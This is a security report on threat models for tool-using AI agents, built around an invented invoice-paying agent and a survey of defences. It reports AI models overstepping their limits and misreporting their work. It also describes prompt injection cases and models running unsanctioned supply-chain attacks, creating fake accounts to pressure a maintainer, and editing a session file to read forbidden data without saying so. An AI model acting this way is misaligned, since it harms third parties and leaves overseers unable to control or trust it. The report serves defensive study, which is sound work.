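# Threat models for tool-using AI agents: the actions, inputs and reports an adversary can control

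## What a tool-using agent is and why it is modelled as an adversary

A tool-using AI agent is a language model combined with ordinary software that acts on its output. On its own, a language model only produces text. Tools are functions, such as "search the mailbox" or "transfer money", that the software runs when the model's output calls them. With tools, an agent can delete files, send messages and move money. Companies use agents because a short instruction in plain language can start a job of many steps. The drawback is that an error or manipulation anywhere in the text can lead to a harmful action, such as moving money out of somebody's bank account.

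A threat model is a written account of what an attacker could do to a system and what the defenders rely on when they claim the attacker could do no more. In most software, the program is what needs protecting from an outside attacker. People who write threat models for agents often treat the language model itself as an attacker. They assume it may send any request, then work out what would stop the harmful ones. This assumption looks extreme for a product that mostly does what people ask, and understanding the reasons for it requires knowing how an agent runs.

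### An agent that pays invoices

Take an invented company that has handed its supplier invoices to an agent with five tools.

| Tool | What the agent sends | What happens if the call runs |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | An invoice number | The text of the invoice, which the supplier wrote, comes back |
| Look up vendors | A vendor's name | The company's own record of that vendor comes back |
| Request approval | The details of a payment | A person receives the request and answers it |
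| Pay | A payee, an amount and an invoice number | Money leaves the company's account |
| Send email | A recipient and a message | The message goes out in the company's name |

Only payments over 1,000 need a person's approval. The daily cap on payments is 5,000, and a bookkeeper checks the books against the bank every three days.

A working day for this agent is a loop:

1. Somebody sets the task: pay the invoices that arrived today. The software around the model gives it that instruction together with a description of each tool.
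2. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here it names the invoice reader and an invoice number. Nothing has happened outside the model yet.
3. The tool runtime, a piece of conventional software, takes the call, runs it and collects the result.
4. The runtime adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model writes another call in the light of everything it has read so far, perhaps to look up the vendor and then to pay.
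5. When the model has no more calls to make, it writes a message to the person who set the task: three invoices paid, 2,140 in total.

Outsiders can influence the agent at step 4, because the invoice, which the supplier wrote, is now in the same stream of text as the company's instruction. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool exchange crosses the boundary between agent and outside world twice, first as the outgoing call and then as the response. A defence that inspects only outgoing calls therefore misses the second crossing.

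The closing message in step 5 can also be wrong, because the model writes it like any other text and nothing in the basic loop makes it match what the runtime did. If the bank moved 3,140, the message can still give the total as 2,140. Anything the agent says about what it did, saw or achieved is a self-report, and is only as reliable as the model that wrote it.

### Proposal, admission and effect

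*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), a preprint from the security start-up ZAST.AI, splits a tool call into three events: proposal, admission and effect. In a proposal, the model emits a candidate action. In admission, a security control authorises that action. The effect is the resulting change in the outside world. For example, the invoice agent makes a proposal when it writes a call to pay a vendor 900. A check then compares the 900 with the approval limit and the day's running total, and admits or refuses the payment. If the payment is admitted, the effect occurs when the bank moves the money.

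Zheng and Yang score a defence by the harmful effects that occur, not by what the model proposed, because they assume a hostile proposal in every attack they run. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, likewise does not count a prohibited action as a security violation if the system blocks it before execution. So if the invoice agent proposes to pay 40,000 to a stranger and the check blocks the payment, the company's security has held. Somebody should still read the log, because a run of such proposals suggests that something has gone wrong with the agent.

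The analysis should also cover what happens after admission, because an action can change between approval and execution. In Zheng and Yang's payment example, a policy gateway approves a transfer to a merchant whom the request identifies by a nickname. A second component, the adapter, is supposed to turn the nickname into the merchant's bank account number but supplies the attacker's instead. The attacker receives the money even though the proposal was harmless and the gateway applied its rule correctly. A signature from the adapter would not help, since it proves only that the adapter produced the output.

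Judging by effects works less well for information. Millstone and colleagues count it as a failure when protected data enters the text the model reads, even if nothing has left the system yet, because the model's next call could send the data out. That seems right for any agent that can also send email. In four of their trials, the agent's final answer contained an exact protected value that had never entered its context. The model had reconstructed the value from what it was allowed to see, so no check on tool results could have prevented the leak.

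Self-reports are another difficult case for the rule. A false report that all suppliers were paid moves no money, but a manager who believes it may ignore a supplier's complaint or approve the next batch. Zheng and Yang's guarantee doesn't cover whether the model's prose is true, which is a reasonable limit for a system that guards payments. But a list of what an agent could do to a company has to include its reports as well as its tool calls.

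### The adversarial executor

The agent carrying out a task is called an adversarial executor when we assume that an adversary chooses everything it sends. This includes which tools it calls, with what arguments, how often and when, as well as the wording of every report. The assumption is only about the agent's output and makes no claim about what happens inside the model. Published adversary models differ on how much else the adversary controls.

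In this report, "executor" always means the agent, and "tool runtime" means the software that runs the tools. Many papers on agents use "executor" for that software, which is usually a trusted part of the system, so a sentence about "the executor" can mean opposite things in two papers. Zheng and Yang avoid this ambiguity by calling the model the "planner" and the component that commits the effect the "finality sink".

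An agent can come to act against the person it works for in at least three ways, even though nobody expects the typical invoice agent to try to steal from its owner. Each way has precedents or a worked-out mechanism.

**Prompt injection** is text, placed in material the agent reads, that the model follows as an instruction. For example, a supplier's invoice might include a line saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the agent should use the new account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this weakness to the fact that language models receive trusted instructions and untrusted data as one stream of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), with nothing at the source to separate them. In one of the eleven real attacks the paper describes, a web page or document planted instructions in the "Memories" feature of the ChatGPT app for Mac. The app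 then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in the address of an invisible image. In another, a comment-like prompt hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys from a developer's machine and send them out through the `ping` command. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its makers had mistakenly allowed `ping` to run without approval.

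**A compromised component** can turn the agent's work against the user even when the model behaves well. One example is the adapter that swaps in the attacker's bank account. Another is a vendor database that returns a false record, so that the invoice agent looks up the right supplier but pays the wrong account. The model itself may also be compromised, if somebody planted a backdoor in its parameters during training. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* neither assumes such a backdoor nor rules one out.

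**A model can pursue a goal beyond its assignment** without an attacker's involvement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the model creating fake identities to deceive software developers in simulations where it was instructed only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people then install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI designed to block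 this kind of activity.

Before an attack, GPT-6 Astra often requested permission, and an automatic response told the model to judge for itself. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The main limitation of these figures, according to AISI, is simulation awareness: the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation. This is a serious caveat for the rates, but it casts less doubt on whether the behaviour occurs, because there are real cases. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in the same month, during AISI's own tests with internet access, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations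 in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI's follow-up study further weakens the excuse that the model thought its targets were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned this way on grounds that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other providers and recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

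Models differ a great deal, though. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in between 0 and 13%. All of this evidence comes from hacking tests, and AISI ran its own with safeguards off. It doesn't show how often an invoice agent would exceed its brief, but it makes it hard to argue that a model will stay within its assignment just because nobody is attacking it.

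The payment system receives the same call to pay 950 to an unfamiliar account whether a forged invoice prompted it, a corrupted database supplied the account, or the model chose the payment as a way to finish its task. Millstone and colleagues therefore let the agent propose any call it can express and design guarantees that do not depend on telling these causes apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to a hostile process whose every request the operating system must handle safely. A design that meets this standard also keeps its guarantees when a company replaces the model behind its agent, which may happen several times a year.

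The main alternative is to make the model itself resist manipulation. The position paper argues against relying on this because attackers have kept getting past model-based defences, first in computer vision and now in language models, without having to work much harder. It conjectures that persistent attackers always will. The record so far supports this conjecture but does not prove it, and the paper accepts that a more robust model leaves less for the other defences to do.

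Treating the agent as hostile reduces the useful work it does. Millstone and colleagues, who work for the data company Redpanda and base their design on its production system, tested agents against mock-ups of two business applications. With their boundary in place, the share of runs with a forbidden disclosure or effect fell from 57.6% to 0.2% in the main comparison. The share of tasks the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, although tasks done both usefully and safely became more common. The evaluation did not cover long-lived human approvals or the production system's controls on writing data, and an agent that pays invoices depends on both.

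### The parts that have to work

If the agent could send anything, other components must protect the company's money. Security engineers call these the **trusted computing base**, meaning everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. For the invoice agent, it includes the software that applies the payment limits, the counter that tracks the day's total, the service that records a person's approval, and the operating system beneath them. It excludes the model and any explanation the model gives for a payment.

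The **reference monitor** is the component in the trusted computing base that allows or refuses each tool call according to a written policy. For the invoice agent, it checks the amount, the approval and the daily cap before a call reaches the pay tool. If the company had put its 1,000 limit only in the agent's instructions, no reference monitor would enforce that limit, and an adversarial executor could ignore the instructions.

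**Complete mediation** means that every path to an effect passes through the reference monitor. Zheng and Yang stress that this has to cover the effect and not just one named tool, since email, a web browser and a command line can all leak the same data. The invoice agent could also move money without calling the pay tool, by emailing a clerk in the company's name and asking for a manual transfer.

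Even with all of this in place, the monitor enforces the policy as written. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists verifying that a policy captures what people meant as an open research problem. If an employee typed 5,000 as the approval limit where the company intended 1,000, a flawless monitor would let the agent send 4,000 to a stranger without approval.

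## Deciding what the adversary controls

Before looking for attacks, a company that wants to protect its money from its own agent needs a diagram of the system to decide which parts it trusts. It then has to decide how much of everything else an adversary may control.

### Drawing the line

*Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes how Microsoft's engineers diagram a system. The diagram shows the programs, the data stores, the people and services at the system's edges, and an arrow for each flow of data between them. Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries, where trusted parts meet untrusted ones.

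In one worked example, a server collects sales figures from laptops. The first draft of the diagram showed the accounting program and the sending program on each laptop. The better draft replaced both programs with a plain box, because an attacker doesn't have to use the company's program and can send the server anything. A language model should also be drawn as a plain box. Its instructions, reasoning and record of good behavior all lie beyond the boundary, so the diagram should show only the messages it can send and receive.

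For the invoice agent, the trusted side holds the tool runtime, the reference monitor with its payment limits, the counter of the day's total, the approval service, the vendor records and the link to the bank. The model is on the other side, and so are the suppliers. Thirteen kinds of message pass between the model and the trusted side:

- Six go out from the model: a call to each of the five tools, and the closing report.
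- Seven come in: the task, the tool descriptions, and a result from each of the five tools.

Two of the outgoing messages, the approval request and the email, travel on to a person who may believe them.

Hernan and colleagues also warn against data that appears from nowhere. Every store on the diagram needs somebody who writes to it and somebody who reads it. If the company asks who writes its vendor records, it may find that suppliers update their own bank details through a web form, which means an untrusted party has been writing to a component on the trusted side.

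Whether to trust the tools is a separate decision. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves tools outside the trusted computing base by default and includes only the parts needed for enforcement. The code that turns a vendor's name into an account number has to be included, as Zheng and Yang's account-swapping adapter shows, but the code that formats an email can be left out.

In a threat model, the easiest paths to miss are the ones nobody designed. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a booking system that their organisation runs for many hotels. In one version, they removed the hotel's identifier from the tools, so that no tool call could name another hotel, and the software read the permitted hotel from a session file instead. No call naming another hotel succeeded. But in 12 of the 56 trials that gave the agent a plausible business reason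 to look at another hotel's data, it still got that data. These agents had a command line, and they used it to edit the session file or write a new one. None mentioned this in its answer.

The session file was part of the test set-up. In the deployed system, a signed token carries the same information, and the server rejected every altered token the researchers sent. The invoice company should ask whether anything on the model's side of the line can write to the limits, approvals or vendor records by any route.

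### Where published adversaries stand

One of the best-known adversaries in computer security is four decades older than tool-using agents. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) studies how two people can exchange a secret over a network that a saboteur has tapped. The saboteur can obtain, alter or replay any message on the network. He is also a legitimate user, so he can start conversations with other people and they can start conversations with him. The only limits Dolev and Yao place on him are that he can't break the encryption, tamper with the directory of public keys, or learn anybody else's private key.

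These powers are enough to defeat a reasonable-looking protocol. E_B(M) is a secret M encrypted with B's public key, so only B can decrypt it. A sends B the message (A, E_B(M), B), which gives the sender, the encrypted text and the receiver. B confirms by returning (B, E_A(M), A). The saboteur, Z, intercepts the first message and sends B (Z, E_B(M), B) in its place. B follows the rules and answers (B, E_Z(M), Z), which Z can decrypt, so Z learns M without breaking the encryption.

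Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted text fixes the protocol, but then adding another layer of encryption makes it breakable again. This is a good reason not to judge a protocol's security by inspection.

Giving the saboteur so much power also let Dolev and Yao settle some cases exactly. For protocols whose users only encrypt and decrypt, they proved that the secret is safe if and only if every message carries a layer of encryption under one of the two users' keys, and no user applies their own private key in forming a reply without also applying their own public key. In the example above, B breaks the second condition by decrypting with B's key and then encrypting only with A's. The definition of safety is deliberately pessimistic, because it counts attacks that work only if A happens to start a conversation at a convenient moment, which may never happen.

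Papers on agents differ in how much they let the adversary control. The narrowest adversary in common use writes text that the agent will read, as in *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026). Baig and colleagues assume a much stronger adversary that chooses every call the model makes.

Other threat models assume the adversary controls the tools. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) covers tools that look harmless from the outside but contain malicious code, which may run only on certain inputs. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes the attacker controls a whole tool server on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A malicious tool on this server can have nearly the same name as a real one, or return a fake error message telling the agent what it must do to get its result. The most successful attack in MSB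 worked 75.83% of the time.

Finally, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, suppose that the company renting out the computer is the attacker.

| Work | What the adversary controls | What the adversary is denied |
|---|---|---|
| Sequeira and Iqbal | Content that the agent retrieves from untrusted sources | The user's request, the system prompt, the software around the model; tampering with content on the network |
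| Baig and colleagues | All text the model reads, and so every call and argument; forged web requests; a valid login with few rights | Signing keys, database passwords, the server's code |
| Ravindran and Deochake | The code and description of one or more tools | The operating system kernel, the hardware, the model's weights, the enforcement software |
| Zhang and colleagues | A tool server, including tool names, descriptions, parameters and responses; outside documents | The model and the user's request |
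| Dolev and Yao | Every message on the network; a legitimate user's account | Other users' private keys, the key directory, any way to break the encryption |
| Bodea and colleagues | The host's operating system, network, storage and scheduler; replaying, forging and delaying messages | The protected hardware; physical, side-channel and denial-of-service attacks |

The assumptions in the right-hand column matter as much as the contents of the middle one. Bodea and colleagues let the adversary control the scheduler, which decides when programs run, but exclude denial-of-service attacks. Their design therefore does not guarantee that the agent will run at all, and an invoice agent on such a machine could miss every payment deadline without violating the paper's claims. Sequeira and Iqbal exclude injections that change only what the agent tells the user, so their defence would not cover a false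 report that all suppliers were paid.

### When one adversary covers another

One adversary dominates another if it can carry out every attack the other can. If a company has shown that its defence withstands every attack by the dominant adversary, it has shown the same for the weaker one. For example, Dolev and Yao also study a weaker saboteur who doesn't wait for other people to start conversations. A protocol that is safe against their full saboteur is also safe against this one, but a protocol that is safe against the weaker saboteur might still fail against the full one.

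The practical reason for choosing a strong adversary, one who chooses the model's output, is that it covers prompt injection. Planted text can at most make the model send some sequence of calls, and this adversary can send the same sequence directly. Baig and colleagues can therefore say that their adversary includes every variety of prompt injection, including those nobody has invented yet.

Some pairs of adversaries can't be ranked by strength, because each can do something the other can't. A malicious tool can copy a confidential file while returning a normal result, even if the model sends nothing unusual. So a defence that withstands any output from the model may still fail against a malicious tool. Similarly, if the approval screen shows the original invoice next to the request, a supplier can mislead the approver with text that the invoice agent never touched.

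The invoice company can account for the supplier by combining the two adversaries into one. From here on, the adversary chooses everything the invoice agent sends and also writes the invoices. Unless otherwise stated, it cannot alter the components on the trusted side of the diagram.

Dominance also requires the security goal and the trusted parts to stay the same. Baig and colleagues aim to keep an agent from reading data its user has no right to see. A proof of that goal gives no assurance about payments, however strong the adversary is. Bodea and colleagues check each component before admitting it and assume that it behaves afterwards, so their result does not cover an adversary who takes over a component later.

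### Whether to concede the model's whole output

People who build defences disagree about whether to assume that an adversary fully controls the model. The main reason to assume this is that the defence's guarantee then doesn't depend on how well the model resists attack. Baig and colleagues argue that if a defence survives a completely compromised agent, evidence that agents are hard to compromise adds nothing to it.

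Their own trials show how unreliable that kind of evidence can be. They planted blatant malicious instructions and counted how often agents obeyed.

| Models | Instructions obeyed |
|---|---|
| Claude | 0 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0 of 30 |
| Earlier GPT models | 18 of 36 |
| Gemini | 27 of 36 |

Claude resisted injection well and Gemini did not, so a company that tested only one of them would have reached a conclusion about models in general that depended on which one it chose. Even a perfect score only gives a probable upper limit on how often a model fails, and can't show that it never will.

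Fokou (2026), in *Parallax*, also treats the whole agent process as hostile and trusts only a separate engine that checks and runs the agent's actions. To test this, Fokou bypassed the model and sent 280 harmful calls straight to the engine. With its default settings, the engine blocked 98.9% of them, so about three got through. Engineers who assume the agent is hostile know that the check must be outside the agent process, but they can still get the check wrong.

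The first objection is that such designs lose too much of what makes agents useful. Sequeira and Iqbal argue that an agent's value lies in handling requests that nobody planned for, and that fixed rules take this away. Their starkest example is CaMeL, which works out the permitted steps from the user's request and then enforces them. On a benchmark they cite, CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks. They are promoting a rival system, so their choice of example isn't neutral. But the loss of usefulness is real, as Millstone and colleagues' agents also fulfilled fewer tasks with their boundary in place.

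The second objection seems more serious for the invoice company, because a guarantee about permissions doesn't prevent harm that the permissions allow. Baig and colleagues tested the usual arrangement, in which the agent names a hotel and the software checks that the user has rights to it. Agents working on one hotel's business asked for another hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials with a plausible pretext, and the software, working as designed, served all 26 requests. The researchers acknowledge that their improved design confines an agent only to what its user may read. For the manager of a large portfolio, that could be dozens of hotels, even when the task concerns only one. Similarly, the invoice company's 1,000 limit allows a payment of 950 to a stranger.

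The partial-trust models are meant to fill that gap by judging whether an action fits the task. Agent-Sentry learns from an agent's past successful runs which tools the agent normally calls and where the values in those calls come from. It allows actions that match and blocks those that clearly don't. It decides some of the remaining cases using a list of known values from trusted sources, and a second language model compares the rest with the user's request. On two public benchmarks, it blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. It might catch a payment to an account that appears only in a supplier's invoice, even when the amount is within the limit.

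These results don't carry over to an adversarial executor, because Agent-Sentry asks the agent itself to state where each value came from. Sequeira and Iqbal don't fully trust these statements, but an adversary who wrote all of them could label a forged account number as the user's own. The paper also leaves ambiguous requests out of scope, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices.

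*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) assumes that the agent means no harm but may plan too eagerly, invent file names or follow planted instructions, so most damage is accidental. The system gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios and 96.7% of a further 630, although Yang notes that the rules had been patched before the second figure was measured and doesn't present it as a test on unseen cases. When the system stops a dangerous command, it can suggest a safer one, such as granting narrower access to a file. This feature makes sense only if the agent is partly trusted, because a hostile agent would ignore the suggestion rather than use it to finish the job.

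Baig and colleagues recommend using both approaches. A reasonable division is to use worst-case checks against losses the company couldn't bear, and partial-trust checks to reduce the harm that remains within those limits. The objection about usefulness applies to defences that block actions. Listing what a hostile agent could send doesn't block anything, so the list can be based on worst-case assumptions without making the agent less useful.

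### Five tools and six deviations

The second step is to go through the agent's messages and ask how each could go wrong. The scheme here uses six deviations: the agent could omit a message, send it malformed, include a harmful value, send it the wrong number of times, send it at the wrong time, or misreport it afterwards. This is a working scheme, not a published standard, and another analyst might reasonably categorize the deviations differently.

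Crossing the six deviations with the invoice agent's five tools gives 30 cells. Each cell below holds one example.

| Tool | Choose a harmful valid value | Omit | Malform | Repeat | Retime | Misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Open an invoice unrelated to the task | Skip one supplier's invoice | Send a file path as the invoice number | Read one invoice thousands of times | Read before a correction arrives | Say an invoice never came |
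| Look up vendors | Pick a vendor with a similar name | Pay without looking | Put a database command in the name | Query until the service slows down | Look up early and pay after the record changes | Say the account matched the record |
| Request approval | Describe a fraud as routine | Keep payments small enough to avoid asking | Leave the payee blank | Ask again after each refusal | Ask when the approver is rushed | Say that a manager approved |
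| Pay | Pay 950 to a stranger | Leave a due invoice unpaid | Send a negative amount | Pay the same invoice twice | Pay before a dispute is settled | Report 2,140 when 3,140 left the account |
| Send email | Send vendor records to an outsider | Fail to pass on a warning | Hide a second recipient in the address field | Flood a supplier with messages | Announce a payment before making it | Say that a notice went out |

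Some cells overlap. An agent that pays one invoice twice under two different invoice numbers has both repeated a payment and chosen a harmful valid value. It matters little which cell includes the example, as long as one does. Hernan and colleagues likewise welcome a little redundancy in their own categories.

The table also shows where a reference monitor can't help. A monitor can block a tool call, such as a large payment that lacks an approval, but it can't force the agent to make a call, so it can't prevent the agent from leaving a supplier unpaid. It also can't catch a false statement in the closing report, because that report isn't a tool call. The company needs another component, or a person, to detect unpaid suppliers and false statements.

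### Comparison with STRIDE

The most familiar checklist for this work is STRIDE, named for the initials of six kinds of threat. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) recommended that Microsoft's product teams use it while designing their software. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes the later version, which goes through a diagram element by element and which non-experts can use. Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) helped teach people how to identify threats from the diagram.

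| STRIDE threat | What it means | Nearest deviations for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be somebody else | Misreport, if the agent claims to speak for a manager |
| Tampering | Changing data or resources improperly | Choose a harmful valid value; malform |
| Repudiation | Doing something and plausibly denying it | Misreport |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong people | Choose a harmful valid value |
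| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Repeat; omit |
| Elevation of privilege | Doing what one has no authority to do | Malform |

STRIDE starts from the security property that an attack destroys, such as confidentiality, while the six deviations start from what the agent can do with a message. The six deviations reveal more threats when the agent already has the authority to pay. A payment to the wrong supplier involves no false identity or stolen privilege. An analyst could classify it as tampering, since Hernan and colleagues define integrity as allowing only appropriate changes by appropriate people, but the word "tampering" would not bring it to mind. Early, late and duplicate payments have no obvious place in STRIDE.

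The symbol used for the model on the diagram also affects which threats an analyst finds. In the chart that Hernan and colleagues use, a program faces all six threats, but an outside party faces only spoofing and repudiation. Drawing the model as an outside party is right for the reasons given above, but an analyst who then checked only that row would miss the other four threats. Those would appear on the arrows leading from the model and in the components that receive its calls.

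STRIDE is still the better tool for those components. For instance, the approval service must verify that an answer came from the approver, and the 30 cells would not cover this spoofing risk. It makes sense to use the six deviations to analyze the agent's messages and STRIDE to analyze the components that have to withstand those deviations.

### Listing states instead of histories

Listing every sequence of calls is impractical, although real attacks often take several steps and a list of single messages may therefore seem too short. With five tools, ten calls can form 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences, even before counting the choices of payee and amount. Sequeira and Iqbal argue more generally that nobody can fully describe an agent's behaviour beforehand, because it can combine its tools in every possible way.

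Most of those orders differ in ways that don't matter. Once 900 has gone to a vendor, the company is in the same position whether the agent looked up that vendor before or after reading the invoice. The next payment depends on the state the earlier calls left, and three yes-or-no facts describe much of that state: whether the company has already paid this invoice, whether an unused approval exists for it, and whether the payment would exceed the daily cap. Together they give eight possible states. Asking about each of the 30 cells in each state makes 240 questions, but many have the same quick answer because, for example, reading an invoice doesn't depend on the cap.

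This covers sequences of any length, provided that the listed state includes everything from the past that can affect what happens next. Suppose the system starts in a safe state, and no message the agent could send in a safe state leads to an unsafe one. Then the first call leaves the system safe, so the second call starts from a safe state and leaves it safe too, and so on for as long as the agent runs.

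The three facts above don't meet this requirement because they leave out whether the agent has read anything confidential, which determines whether its next email could leak confidential information. Ravindran and Deochake give reading confidential data and then sending an email as a standard case of calls that are acceptable separately but dangerous together, and Yang's system checks for seven such chains. Adding whether the agent has read anything confidential as a fourth fact doubles the list to 480 questions, which is still manageable.

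Forgotten state can be much harder to spot than this. Baig and colleagues describe the common practice of speeding up software by keeping database connections open and passing them from one user to the next. In their system, each connection carries a record of which hotels its user may see. If the software passes on a connection without resetting that record, the next user can read the previous user's data, even though every query is correct and nothing looks wrong in the log. They avoided the problem by opening a new connection for each request, which took about 0.64 seconds each time, measured over a slow private network link. They suspect that somebody trying to make the system faster will one day reintroduce the problem.

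## Harmful actions made of valid calls

An agent can harm its company without making an unusual call. If the invoice agent pays 950 to the wrong supplier, the call contains a real payee, an amount under the approval limit and an existing invoice, so only the choice of payee is harmful. The agent can also do harm by making no call, such as by leaving an invoice unpaid until the supplier stops deliveries. The table of deviations lists these cases as "choose a harmful valid value" and "omit", and checking the form of calls detects neither.

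### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that prepares users' code to run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and opened it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

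Neither program malfunctioned. The compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the permission for its own directory, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler could reject output files in other directories, but users had good reasons to want them. It could reject files in its own directory, but some users might have legitimate access there. It could reject the billing file by name, but other files in the directory were sensitive too. Tymshare added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, then found that some programs needed more than two.

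Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them to give, and knowing the file's name would not help.

The invoice agent has the same problem. It pays with the company's authority over its bank account, but the payee may come from text that a supplier wrote. An honest agent misled by a forged invoice is a confused deputy. If the agent is itself adversarial, the confused deputy is the tool runtime, which uses the company's bank credentials to pay whomever the agent names. The fix therefore belongs in the runtime or in the reference monitor that guards it. For instance, the vendor lookup could return a reference to a vendor's record, and the pay tool could accept only such references.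 The agent then couldn't pay an account missing from the company's records, though it could still pass the wrong vendor's reference.

### Permission for a tool and permission for its arguments

A company that gives its agent the pay tool has decided that the agent may make payments, but not yet which ones. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls control over which tools an agent has "capability gating", using "capability" more loosely than Hardy does. Per-call authorisation decides whether a particular call, with its actual values, may run. Checking the format of the arguments can't replace it, because an attacker's account number has the same format as a supplier's.

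Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three widely available agent frameworks to find out what happens by default between the model's tool call and its effect.

| Software | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | That the tool exists and, in common cases, that the arguments have the right form | Whether the values are allowed |
| LlamaIndex | That the tool exists | Whether the values are allowed |
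| Stripe Agent Toolkit | That the action is on a fixed list and within the scope of the company's access key | Whether this amount, customer or payment is allowed |

All three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none had a default check on argument values that blocked the call when the result was uncertain. Companies can add such a check, so the finding is about defaults and doesn't show a flaw in any deployed product. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote servers, which may apply further checks.

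Mellafe Zuvic simulated a compromised model with a fixed output, a call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default path made the change in a mock payment system. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the identical call through ScopeGate, a reference monitor that compares arguments with a policy written by the company's staff. ScopeGate blocked it because the account wasn't on the approved list. It also blocked 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. Mellafe Zuvic treats these results as evidence about those attempts only, which is right because one person designed both ScopeGate and the test.

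The approved list and the payment limits protect the company only if the model can't change them. Mellafe Zuvic extends this requirement to indirect influence, such as when a language model drafts a policy before the agent is switched on.

### Trusted values that nobody authorised

An agent that can only pay approved accounts can still pay one supplier's invoice to another supplier. Both accounts are genuine and come from the company's own records. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2027) calls a value like the wrong supplier's account "trusted-but-unauthorized". In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A defence that only blocks values from untrusted sources would allow this email.

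Their system, IntentFlow, sits between the model and the tools and uses three pieces of information about each argument:

- **Its role.** An argument is authority-bearing if changing it can change whom or what the call reaches, or the authority with which it runs. The recipient of an email is authority-bearing, but the subject line is not.
- **Its source.** IntentFlow traces the value to the user's request, an internal document, an injected document or an unknown origin.
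- **The user's intent.** A language model turns the request into a list of what the user authorised, and a hand-made directory translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses.

In its stricter settings, IntentFlow lets an authority-bearing value through only if the user's request authorises it and its source is acceptable for the value's role. The researchers tested this on 50 legitimate tasks and 50 attacks that used trusted but wrong values. They compared it with simpler checks, including their own approximation of CaMeL's.

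| Check | Attacks that ran | Legitimate tasks that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Intent only | 2 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| CaMeL-style, which needs the exact value in the request | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| IntentFlow | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

On a broader set of 200 attacks, IntentFlow let 24 through, compared with 101 for the source check alone. All 24 changed the content of a message, file or event but not the authority-bearing arguments. An agent under IntentFlow could therefore still send a fraudulent message to a permitted recipient, a risk that Ameur and colleagues exclude from their threat model.

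These results depend on help that a real company wouldn't have. The researchers supplied the correct intent for each task and marked any documents that contained injections. They also declared the role of every argument by hand. When their software had to infer roles for unfamiliar tools, it missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing arguments, which would then have skipped the strict check. IntentFlow also completed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests in a separate test of tasks that named a network address. Asking a person about the unresolved cases raised this to 28, assuming the person always answered correctly.

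### Fixing where a value has to come from

The request "Pay the invoices that arrived today" names no payee to compare a payment against, so IntentFlow's rules would require it to block each payment or ask a person about it. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) proposes handling such requests by specifying the source of a value when the user hasn't given the value itself.

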